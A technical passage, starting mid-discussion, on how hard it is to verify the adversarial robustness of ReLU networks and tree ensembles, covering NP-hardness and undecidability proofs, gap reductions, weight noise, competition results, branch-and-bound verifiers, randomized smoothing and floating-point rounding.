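When a ReLU network runs on its own output for $T$ steps, as in a control loop, deciding whether it can reach a forbidden region ranges from NP-complete to undecidable, depending on how the instance limits $T$. Bournez and colleagues show in another unreviewed preprint that width 4 is enough for all of these results.

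Their network simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves a head along a tape of symbols. The network's state is four numbers. The first stores the tape to the left of the head, again in base-4 digits 1 and 3, and the second stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. When the head moves, a digit moves between these two numbers. The third is working space. Applying the network a fixed number of times carries out one step of the machine.

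The fourth number detects invalid inputs. A network cannot convert the points of a box into different valid encodings, because any continuous function from a convex region into the set of valid encodings is constant. Instead, if the head reaches an invalid digit, the fourth number rises above 0 and never falls again. A target region that requires this number to be 0 therefore excludes runs that depend on invalid digits. The fractal gadget checks a fixed number of digits in advance, but this test checks each digit when the machine uses it, so it works for runs of any length.

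This explains how the complexity depends on $T$. If $T$ is written in unary, the machine has time to check a certificate that the attacker puts on its tape by choosing the starting state. If $T$ is written in binary, the machine can run for exponentially many steps and check an exponentially long certificate. With no limit on $T$, a universal Turing machine, which can run any program stored on its tape, gives one fixed network for which deciding whether it reaches a target region amounts to the halting problem. No verifier can decide every case, even if the starting state is known exactly.

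These results rule out a general method whose running time depends only on the controller's width, but not methods that restrict how the system behaves. For example, the simulation extracts digits by stretching distances fourfold, so it cannot run on a network that brings every two states closer together. Width 1 also remains easy when $T$ is written in unary. Finite precision removes the undecidability, because a state of four 64-bit numbers has at most $2^{256}$ possible values and every run must eventually repeat one. But $2^{256}$ is about $10^{77}$, so waiting for a repetition is impractical for verifying a controller.

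## Hardness of approximate answers and of networks with random noise

Most of the reductions so far depend on exact answers. The one-hidden-layer network for 3-SAT, for example, has a largest output of $n/2$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $n/2 - 1$ if it is not. With 1,000 variables, a verifier has to tell 500 from 499. There might still be a fast algorithm that estimates the largest output to within 1%, and small random errors in thousands of weights could shift the output by more than 1. Multiplying the output by 1,000 doesn't help, because it enlarges both kinds of error as much as the gap.

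A gap reduction addresses this objection by guaranteeing a margin between yes-instances and no-instances, ideally one that grows in proportion to the network's size. Such reductions usually start from a source problem that already has a gap.

### Satisfiable, or at most nine tenths

If every clause in a formula contains three different variables, a random assignment makes each clause false with probability 1/8. It therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so some assignment satisfies at least that many. An algorithm can find such an assignment by fixing the variables one at a time so that the expected number of true clauses never falls.

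Håstad (2002) proved in *Some optimal inapproximability results* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on this. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $7/8 + \varepsilon$ of the clauses. With $\varepsilon = 1/40$, the fraction is 9/10. This is a promise problem, so an algorithm may give either answer on formulas in between.

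An ordinary reduction to 3-SAT guarantees only that every assignment violates at least one clause in a no-instance. To get a constant fraction, Håstad uses probabilistically checkable proofs, which a randomised checker can test by reading only a constant number of bits. The checker always accepts a correct proof of a true statement, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement with at least some fixed probability. It uses so few random bits that there are only polynomially many possible tests. We can treat the bits of the proof as Boolean variables and write each test as a few clauses. If the statement is true, some assignment satisfies all the clauses. If it is false, every assignment fails at least a fixed fraction of the tests, and so violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Before Håstad, the best result of this kind ruled out only algorithms that guarantee more than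 77/80 of the optimum.

### Why the earlier network loses the gap

A formula with a gap doesn't always produce a network with a gap. One example is the formula made of the eight clauses that contain each of three variables once, with each clause repeated $k$ times. Every assignment violates $k$ of the $8k$ clauses, so the earlier network outputs $3/2 - k$ at every Boolean input. But at the input (1, 1/2, 1/2), the literals of each clause add up to 1 or 2, so there are no penalties and the output is 1/2. The largest output is therefore only 1 below $n/2 = 3/2$, however large $k$ is.

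The network adds one reward for each variable that is 0 or 1, but a variable may occur in many clauses. Giving such a variable a fractional value can therefore avoid many penalties while losing one reward.

### Four ReLU units for each clause

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a technical report by Mojtaba Soltanalian from July 2026, gives the reward once per occurrence instead. Let $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3$ be the values of a clause's literals, each $x_i$ or $1 - x_i$ as before. The clause contributes

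$$\frac{2}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \text{ReLU}\left(\ell_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3}{3} - \frac{1}{3}\right),$$

and the network's output is the sum over all clauses. At Boolean inputs, each true literal earns $\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{3}$, and the fourth unit takes back whatever exceeds 1/3.

| True literals | From the three literal units | Subtracted by the fourth unit | Contribution |
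|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A true clause thus contributes 1/3 and a false one nothing. For a formula with $m$ clauses, Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs cannot do better than Boolean ones, so

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} g(x) = \frac{m - u^*}{3},$$

where $u^*$ is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can violate.

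For the eight clauses over three variables, the input (1, 1, 1) makes three literals true in one clause, two in each of three clauses, one in each of another three, and none in the last. The output is 7/3, as it is at every other Boolean input, because each assignment violates exactly one clause. At (1, 1/2, 1/2), where the earlier network failed, every clause contributes 0. If we repeat the clauses $k$ times, the largest output is $7k/3$, while a satisfiable formula of the same size would reach $8k/3$, so the gap now grows with the number of violated clauses.

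### Why rounding never lowers the output

Let $\delta$ be the distance from a literal's value $\ell$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Then

$$\frac{2}{3}\,\text{ReLU}\left(\ell - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{\ell - \delta}{3}.$$

If $\ell \leq 1/2$, then $\delta = \ell$, so both sides are 0. If $\ell > 1/2$, then $\delta = 1 - \ell$ and both sides equal $(2\ell - 1)/3$.

Now let $S$ be the sum of a clause's three literal values and $D$ the sum of their distances. The fourth unit subtracts $\max(0, S - 1)/3$, so the clause contributes

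$$\frac{\min(S, 1) - D}{3}.$$

Round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with 1/2 going up, and compare the clause before and after.

- If the clause is true after rounding, it now contributes 1/3. Before rounding it contributed at most 1/3, because $\min(S, 1) \leq 1$ and $D \geq 0$.
- If the clause is false after rounding, all its literals have moved down to 0, so each distance was equal to the literal's value and $D = S$. The clause contributed $(\min(S, 1) - S)/3$, which is at most 0, and now contributes exactly 0.

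For $(X_1 \vee X_2 \vee X_3)$ at (0.8, 0.4, 0.1), $S = 1.3$ and $D = 0.7$, so the contribution is 0.1. Rounding to (1, 0, 0) raises it to 1/3. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the contribution is −1/15, and rounding raises it to 0. Soltanalian's proof adds up the gains and losses over the whole formula, but the comparison holds for each clause separately.

Håstad's theorem lets the reduction start from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least $m/10$ of their $m$ clauses false under every assignment. The largest output is $m/3$ in the first case and at most $(m - m/10)/3 = 3m/10$ in the second. Soltanalian sets the decision threshold halfway between these values, at $19m/60$, which leaves a margin of $m/60$ on each side. For 600 clauses, the largest output is either 200 or at most 180, and the threshold is 190.

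This becomes a robustness instance with the same input, $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$, and the same L-infinity budget, 1/2, as for the earlier network. At that input each clause contributes −1/6, so the output is below the threshold for every formula. An attack exists if the formula is satisfiable, and if every assignment violates a tenth of the clauses, the output stays at least $m/60$ below the threshold for all inputs within the budget.

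### How approximate an answer may be

Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an input in the box whose output is more than 9/10 of the largest. With a small enough $\varepsilon$ in Håstad's theorem, the same holds for any fraction above 7/8. Froese and colleagues also prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

However, a multiplicative factor depends on where zero lies. If we subtract $3m/10$ from the output of Soltanalian's network, the largest output becomes $m/30$ for a satisfiable formula and at most 0 for a no-instance. Any multiplicative approximation, however poor, must then distinguish the two cases, even though we changed only one constant. For questions about noise, comparing the margin with the effect of small weight changes is more informative.

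The preprint *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* extends Håstad's gap to networks with one input and four units per layer. The output can reach 0 for a satisfiable formula, while for a no-instance it is at least $(1/8 - \eta)m$ on all of [0, 1], for any constant $\eta$ between 0 and 1/8. This margin grows with $m$, but the networks need extremely large weights, so a tiny relative error in one weight could change the output by far more than the margin.

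### Noise in every weight

Hard networks might depend on weights that fit together exactly, so small random changes could make them easy to verify. We can test this idea with smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the network, random noise changes its weights and constants, and we average the verifier's running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng introduced this approach to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice.

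In Soltanalian's model, each weight or constant $q$ becomes $q + \sigma Z$, with $Z$ drawn independently each time from a standard normal distribution. The model then rounds the result to a multiple of $2^{-B}$, where $B$ is the length in bits of the longest number in the instance, and clips it to [−2, 2]. The box of inputs and the decision threshold stay the same. The theorem uses the noise level $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, while the original weights lie between −1 and 1.

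We bound the effect by calculating how far the output can move, at any input in the box, when a single number changes by 1. Changing a weight or constant of a hidden unit by 1 changes that unit's value by at most 1, because the inputs lie in [0, 1], and clipping ensures that the output layer multiplies this change by at most 2. Changing an output weight moves the output in proportion to the unit's value, which is at most 1/2 for a literal unit and 2/3 for the fourth unit.

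| Numbers in one clause's gadget | How many | Largest effect of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and constants of the literal units | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Output weights of the literal units | 3 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Weights and constant of the fourth unit | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Output weight of the fourth unit | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The effects add up to about 22.2 per clause. A normal random variable with mean zero has an average absolute value of about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average change to each number is about 0.0004. The bound on the total disturbance therefore averages about $0.0086m$, roughly half the margin of $m/60 \approx 0.0167m$.

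For 600 clauses, this is about 5.2, while the margin is 10. The total is a sum of thousands of independent terms, so it is usually close to its average, with a standard deviation here of about 0.05. Soltanalian proves that the noise changes the answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$, which for 600 clauses is about $3 \times 10^{-33}$. The proof assumes at least 64 clauses, which we can ensure by taking 64 copies of the formula with separate variables.

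The argument needs Håstad's theorem because, if a no-instance guaranteed only one false clause, the largest outputs in the two cases would differ by 1/3, leaving a margin of 1/6 on each side. The bound on the disturbance for 600 clauses would still be about 5.2. To keep the bound below the margin, the noise level would have to shrink in proportion to $1/m$ as the formula grows.

If the original numbers all had few digits, rounding to their precision could remove the noise. To prevent this, Soltanalian also adds an input and a ReLU unit with weight $2^{-20}$ and constant −1. Without noise, this unit always outputs 0, but including it forces $B$ to be at least 20, so the rounding is much finer than the noise.

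### From a surviving answer to a hardness theorem

Suppose some complete verifier runs in polynomial time, averaged over the noise, for every original network. We could then use it to decide 3-SAT as follows.

1. Turn the formula into one with a gap, using Håstad's reduction, and build the network.
2. Draw the noise and add it to the weights.
3. Run the verifier on the noisy network, but stop after 100 times its expected running time.
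4. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier finds that the output can exceed the threshold.

This procedure can fail in three ways. The noise changes the answer with probability at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1/100, since a running time exceeds 100 times its average at most that often. Finally, a computer can only approximate the normal distribution, and Soltanalian makes the approximation good enough to add at most another 1/100. The total probability of failure is far below 1/3.

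The class BPP contains the problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. If BPP does not contain all of NP, then by the theorem no complete verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, its bit length and $1/\sigma$ for every original network. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because BPP contains P. The theorem already holds at $\sigma = 2^{-11}$ for networks with one hidden layer whose hidden units each have at most three inputs.

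Once the noise is fixed, verification is the ordinary problem of deciding whether an attack exists. Wurm studies a different problem, in which the weights are uncertain and the adversary chooses them as well as the input.

Soltanalian notes that other gap reductions would also work. For example, a network that adds up $|x_i - x_j|$ over all edges of a graph needs two ReLU units per edge. Its largest output on $[0,1]^n$ is the size of the maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split in two. Rounding works here for a different reason. The output is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so one of the endpoints 0 and 1 is at least as good as any value between them. On a triangle, the input $(0, 1, 1/2)$ gives $1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2$, and moving the last input to 0 or 1 also gives 2. Håstad proves a gap for maximum cut too.

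### Computational checks and limits of the theorem

Soltanalian checked the formula for the maximum on 18 random 3-SAT formulas with 4 to 7 variables and 18 to 47 clauses. Trying all assignments gave the smallest number of false clauses, and an integer-programming solver independently maximised the outputs of the networks, which had 72 to 188 ReLU units. The maxima from the formula and the solver agreed to within $10^{-14}$.

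In a further experiment, Soltanalian added noise to the network for the eight clauses over three variables, and to the network for a satisfiable variant that replaces one clause with a copy of another. With three inputs, the largest output must occur where three planes meet, each either a face of the box or a plane on which some unit switches on. There are 32 units and 6 faces, so a program can test all 8,436 triples. Soltanalian computed the exact maximum for 300 noisy copies of each network at each of ten noise levels, then combined randomly chosen results to simulate networks of up to 128 separate blocks.

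At a noise level of 0.042, the correct answer survived in 69.5% of cases with one block and 99.1% with 128 blocks. This noise is about 86 times the level in the theorem, which suggests that the proof's constant is conservative. At 0.063, the noise systematically shifted the maximum to one side, and adding blocks did not bring the success rate close to 100%. The theorem does not cover noise this large.

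The technical report has a single author, who acknowledges substantial use of large language models to explore and audit the proof, design the experiments and draft the text. The maximum formula and the table of effects are short enough to check by hand, but the sampling argument requires more work or more trust. The noise is random, but an adversary still chooses a worst-case original network, so the theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on trained networks. It also does not rule out fast algorithms for restricted classes, such as networks with few inputs.

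### Approximating the smallest attack

A gap in the output measures how far an attack gets past the decision threshold, but users of a verifier often want to know the size of the smallest attack. An incomplete verifier can give a lower bound on this size by certifying some budget $r$, and we would like the true minimum $r_0$ to be at most $\alpha r$ for a known factor $\alpha$.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on this factor for L1. The proof reduces from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest of the given sets that together contain all $n$ elements. A simple greedy algorithm comes within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the optimum, and no polynomial-time algorithm does substantially better unless P = NP.

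The network has one input $u_j$ for each of the $d$ sets, and the attacker starts at the origin. For each input, two ReLU units compute

$$t_j = \text{ReLU}\left(u_j - 1 + \tfrac{1}{d}\right) - \text{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{d} - u_j\right).$$

These are the same two units as in the faulty Boolean gadget of *Reluplex*, but with one sign reversed. The value $t_j$ is now negative near 0, zero in the middle and positive only above $1 - 1/d$. For each element, the network computes the largest $t_j$ among the sets that contain it, and it outputs the smallest of these values. An attack has to make the output positive, so every element must belong to a set whose input exceeds $1 - 1/d$.

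With the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {1, 4}, the network's output at the origin is −1/4. The smallest cover has two sets, such as {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Raising the inputs for these two sets to just over 3/4 gives an attack with an L1 size of just over 1.5. In general, the size of the smallest attack is just over $1 - 1/d$ times the number of sets in the smallest cover, so approximating the smallest attack size is as hard as approximating the smallest cover size.

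Weng and colleagues state that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest L1 attack within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$, "where n is the number of neurons". In the proof, however, $n$ is the number of elements in the set-cover instance, and the network has additional units for the sets and for computing maxima and minima. With 1,000 elements and a million units, $\ln n$ is about 6.9 if $n$ counts elements but 13.8 if it counts units. Since the network's size is polynomial in the size of the set-cover instance, the proof still rules out approximation within any constant factor, and within some constant multiple of the logarithm of the number of units. It does not establish the abstract's bound of $0.99 \ln n$ when $n$ is the number of neurons.

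The gap is in the size of the attack, while the network's output is only $1/d$ at the input that sets a whole cover to 1. With 1,000 sets, the output rises from −0.001 to 0.001, so the theorem doesn't show that verification stays hard when there is noise in the weights.

Much larger factors are also hard to achieve if the network may contain large numbers. Wurm constructs a ReLU network that outputs the number of true clauses at Boolean inputs and 0 at $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$. Its output at a real input is never higher than its output at the Boolean input obtained by rounding. Unlike Soltanalian's network, it does not need its inputs restricted to a box, because it clamps the value of every literal to [0, 1]. We can add one more input $x_0$, starting at 0, and add $\text{ReLU}(x_0 - R)$ to the output. The model predicts +1 if the total is at least $m - 1/2$.

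If the formula is satisfiable, an attack of L1 size $n/2$ exists. If it is unsatisfiable, the clauses contribute at most $m - 1$, and the attacker has to push $x_0$ beyond $R$. Choosing $R = 2^n \cdot n/2$ adds only about $n + \log_2 n$ bits to the network, so an algorithm that approximated the smallest attack within a factor of $2^n$ could decide 3-SAT. The same argument works for every Lp norm with $p \geq 1$, since a satisfying assignment is at most $n/2$ away, and in the unsatisfiable case $x_0$ still has to move by more than $R$.

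## What the proofs mean for verifiers and models in use

If P differs from NP, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every instance, even if all the instances are ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The theorem does not imply that a particular trained model cannot be verified, though people sometimes draw that conclusion.

### From a class of models to one model

A hardness theorem describes how running time grows over an infinite family of instances. It shows that every fast verifier fails on some instances, but those may all involve networks that nobody would train, such as encodings of 3-SAT formulas. The theorem cannot show that any single instance is hard, because the answer for one model, one input and one budget is either yes or no, and a program that just prints the right answer is fast.

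The graph network of Lu and colleagues comes closest to an exception because verification is hard even for that one fixed model, but a verifier may still be fast on the graphs that occur in practice.

An exponential-time algorithm also need not take long to run. If its running time grows like $1.01^n$ for $n$ ReLU units, this factor is only about 20 for 300 units.

The theorem also applies to attackers. A fast method that found an attack whenever one exists would decide whether one exists, so no such method exists unless P = NP. Simple attacks that follow the gradient of the model's output still usually succeed against image classifiers trained without any defence, so the theorem does not show that models are safe. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 180 instances on image classifiers,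 some trained in the ordinary way and others for robustness. The winning tool found attacks on 131 of them, with an average time limit of at most two minutes.

A defender who relies on attacks being hard to find would need instances that are hard on average, as in cryptography, but NP-hardness guarantees only that some hard instances exist. The theorem about random noise in the weights does not establish average-case hardness either, since it starts from a worst-case network. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to how hard trained models are to verify or attack.

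### Branch and bound

The network for the maximum of two numbers shows how a complete verifier can avoid trying every activation pattern. With both features in [0, 1], the question was whether the output

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

can exceed 1.5, and interval bounds showed only that it is at most 2. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a tighter method called CROWN, which encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If the weighted sum $z$ of a unit lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the upper line is

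$$\text{ReLU}(z) \leq \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l).$$

In the example, $x_1 - x_2$ ranges over [−1, 1], so the first unit outputs at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. The other two units output exactly $x_2$ and 0, because $x_2$ is never negative. Therefore

$$N \leq \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + x_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2} \leq \frac{3}{2},$$

which certifies the input without any split.

If the decision threshold were 1.2, this bound would be too loose, and the verifier would branch on the state of the first unit. If the unit is on, the output is $(x_1 - x_2) + x_2 = x_1$. If it is off, the output is $x_2$. Both are at most 1, so the model is robust.

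Three units have eight activation patterns, but the verifier needed only two cases. It has to split a unit only if the unit is unstable, meaning its weighted sum can change sign within the budget. With $k$ unstable units there are at most $2^k$ cases, and with a good bound the verifier can often settle a case before fixing all its units. When the budget is small, most units are usually stable.

The tool α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois, combines these bounds with branching. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, and it adds each split to the bounds through a multiplier instead of solving a linear program. This lets a graphics processor (GPU) handle thousands of cases at once. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from SAT solvers to record combinations of unit states that cannot occur and skip them later.

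Because only unstable units need splitting, two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. Suppose a unit's weighted sum $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so that the unit outputs $z$. We can replace its output with

$$2 + \text{ReLU}(z - 2) - \text{ReLU}(2 - z),$$

which also equals $z$ but contains two unstable units. A benchmark called Relusplitter makes changes of this general kind to older test networks. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of its 220 instances, and the next best tool solved 77.

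### What complete verifiers solve

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020, now runs all verifiers on machines of equal cost. Each instance has a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours. In the regular track of 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. This figure slightly overstates the tool's ability, because 1,080 of the instances concern two small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units each. In the extended track, which contains benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted for, it solved 606 of 749 instances and left 19% unsolved.

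| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 0 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 25 (12.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 71 (35.5%) |
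| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 75 (37.5%) |

The time limit was 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu, and 100 seconds for each of the last three benchmarks.

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLU units, far too many to try every activation pattern. When researchers first verified these networks, single instances took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances within the time limit.

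The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but a far larger share of their instances remains unsolved. Some VGG-16 instances let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves little to verify, while the transformers contain non-linear operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes, however, that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

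Three tools solved every 3-SAT formula that was encoded as a network using the construction from the hardness proof. The formulas have at most 100 variables, and SAT solvers also handle random formulas of that size easily. The hardness would appear only with larger formulas. The verifier PyRAT found all 50 attacks in this benchmark but proved only 9 of the 50 robust instances, which fits the difference between NP and coNP.

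The team that proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed the images that plain CROWN can certify, and for the transformers it also removed images with attacks that were easy to find. The remaining images were harder than a random sample, so the unsolved shares are not the proportion of ordinary images that verifiers cannot handle. The tests are mild in other respects. For the transformers, each colour value may change by only 1/255, and the two networks have few layers and classify only about 60% of unperturbed images correctly.

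Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, a Stony Brook University tool that was not in the 2025 ranking.

### More processors

Vorobyov and Ilyushin test two methods of distributing α,β-CROWN's computation over two GPUs. They want to save memory, because the standard implementation has to fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on one device.

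The first method splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with 262,144 hidden units, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But it replaces some CROWN bounds with interval bounds, which makes the results looser, and this effect grows quickly with depth. On one six-layer network, a bound loosened by 792, which left it valid but far too loose to be useful.

The second method stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer only when the computation needs it. The bounds stay identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a robustness proof for a large CIFAR-100 network. During branch and bound, however, the slopes that the verifier adjusts for each unit take up more memory than the weights, and dividing the weights does not shrink the slopes.

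Distributing the cases across processors would save time, but only by a constant factor. If every further split doubles the number of cases, doubling the number of processors allows one more level of splitting in the same time, and 1,024 processors allow ten more levels than one processor does.

### Incomplete bounds

The simplest way to avoid the hardness is to compute bounds and never branch, but the verifier then answers "unknown" for some robust models. The CIFAR-100 benchmark contains only images that CROWN leaves undecided without branching. With branching, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 instances robust and found attacks on 29, so the network was robust on at least half of the undecided inputs in this sample.

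### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the model instead of analysing it. Given a classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ adds random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of $x$ and returns the class that $f$ predicts most often. If that class has probability at least $p > 1/2$, then $g$ keeps its prediction for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

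where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The method only has to run $f$, so it works for models of any size and structure.

If $\sigma = 0.25$ and $f$ gives the same class on 1,000 noisy copies of an image, then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies an L2 budget of about 0.62. If 100,000 copies agree, the certified budget rises only to about 0.95. These budgets are small against an L-infinity attacker. Changing each of 784 features by $\varepsilon$ gives an L2 distance of $28\varepsilon$, so a budget of 0.62 covers only $\varepsilon = 0.022$.

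This does not contradict the hardness theorems. The certificate applies to $g$ and does not establish whether $f$ is robust. It also gives only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest attack, and it may be wrong with a small probability because $p$ is estimated from a sample. Each prediction of $g$ needs many runs of $f$, and the noise can reduce accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues mention a variant for tree models whose guarantees are certain, but it handles only decision stumps.

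### Training models to be verifiable

One can also choose a model that is easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues do this for tree ensembles with the large-spread condition, which requires thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the attacker's budget.

Suppose one tree tests $x_1 \leq 10$, another tests $x_1 \leq 11$, and the attacker can move $x_1$ from 10.5 by up to 1. The best attack on the first tree may need $x_1 \leq 10$, while the best attack on the second needs $x_1 > 11$. No input satisfies both, so the verifier has to consider the two trees together. If the thresholds were 10 and 13, no input would be within 1 of both, and attacks on the two trees would never conflict. The 3-SAT encoding depends on such conflicts. All its trees test their features at 1/2, so it violates this separation condition for every positive budget.

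For L-infinity, verification then takes linear time. The verifier finds the reachable leaf in each tree that helps the attacker most, adds up the gains, and checks whether the total is enough to change the prediction. For L0 and L1, it uses the dynamic programme for knapsack.

To train such ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used program that builds trees one after another. Once a tree has used a threshold on a feature, later trees cannot use another threshold too close to it on the same feature. This can block a feature entirely and may stop training early.

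They compared the results with ordinary LightGBM models on three tasks: telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST images, telling 2s from 6s in MNIST images, and detecting web spam. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For the ordinary models, existing verifiers had 10 seconds per input. If a verifier ran out of time, the input counted as non-robust for the lower bound and as robust for the upper bound.

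| Task and budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, L-infinity 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Web spam, L-infinity 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 ± 0.18 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, L0 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST, L1 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Web spam, L0 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.79 |

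In the first row, the verifier ran out of time on about 42% of the test inputs, so the ordinary model's robustness is between 0.47 and 0.89. The large-spread model's robustness is exactly 0.88, but this does not prove that it is more robust, since the ordinary model might reach 0.89. On MNIST under L0, the large-spread model is clearly better, because the ordinary one reaches 0.65 at most. On Fashion-MNIST under L1, the large-spread model is worse. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the large-spread models ending up much smaller than the ordinary ones.

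A second experiment compared verification times for ordinary and large-spread models of equal size on 500 test inputs. On Fashion-MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.015, SILVA, a verifier for ordinary tree ensembles, took 3,448 seconds, while the specialised verifier for large-spread models took 4. But on MNIST with a budget of 0.01, SILVA took 1 second and the specialised verifier took 13. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this and note that NP-hard problems can be easy in specific cases.

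The main drawback is that the developer must choose the norm and the budget before training. If the features range over [0, 1], a budget of 0.015 allows at most 34 trees to test the same feature, while a budget of 0.1 allows only five. Even with the small budgets in the experiments, the L0 and L1 models for web spam lost up to 0.03 in accuracy.

The approach also covers some properties that suit security tasks better than a norm does. For example, Calzavara and colleagues used two collections of Twitter spam to check how far a spammer can lower the model's score by changing only the features that are easy to manipulate. The large-spread models stayed within the chosen limits on every test input. Checking one property on 63,401 web addresses took at most 12 seconds.

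Designers of neural networks can make a similar trade. For instance, two-level lattice networks have a structure that allows fast verification algorithms. The 2025 competition included 32 instances with two-input networks of this kind, and five general-purpose tools solved all of them.

### Real-number proofs and floating-point execution

Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. This rounding can break properties that hold for real numbers. For example, the SoftSign function, $x/(1 + |x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows when computed with real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at $x = 15$ and about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.00000286$. Adding 1 to the larger input produces a number exactly halfway between two representable ones, and the computer rounds it up, which makes the denominator too large.

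The order of operations also affects the result, because $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b + c)$ can round differently. Two programs that run the same network may disagree, and ONNX, the common file format for networks, does not specify these details. A certificate for the real-valued network may therefore not hold for the program people run.

If the verifier proves that the original class wins by more than the largest possible rounding error, the certificate also holds for the program. For a sum of 1,000 products, each at most 1 in absolute value, the standard error bound in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1000 \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot 1000 \approx 0.06$, whatever the order of the additions. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but in a deep network the bounds compound from layer to layer. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds account for floating-point rounding. Rounding is less of a problem for tree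 ensembles because it affects only the sum of the scores, not the comparisons between features and thresholds.

One could instead verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the examples and incorrect ones on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

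Rounding also complicates the search for attacks. In 2025 the competition's organisers found attacks that worked on one type of hardware but not on another, so they scored the results twice, once accepting only attacks that worked exactly in the evaluation environment and once allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

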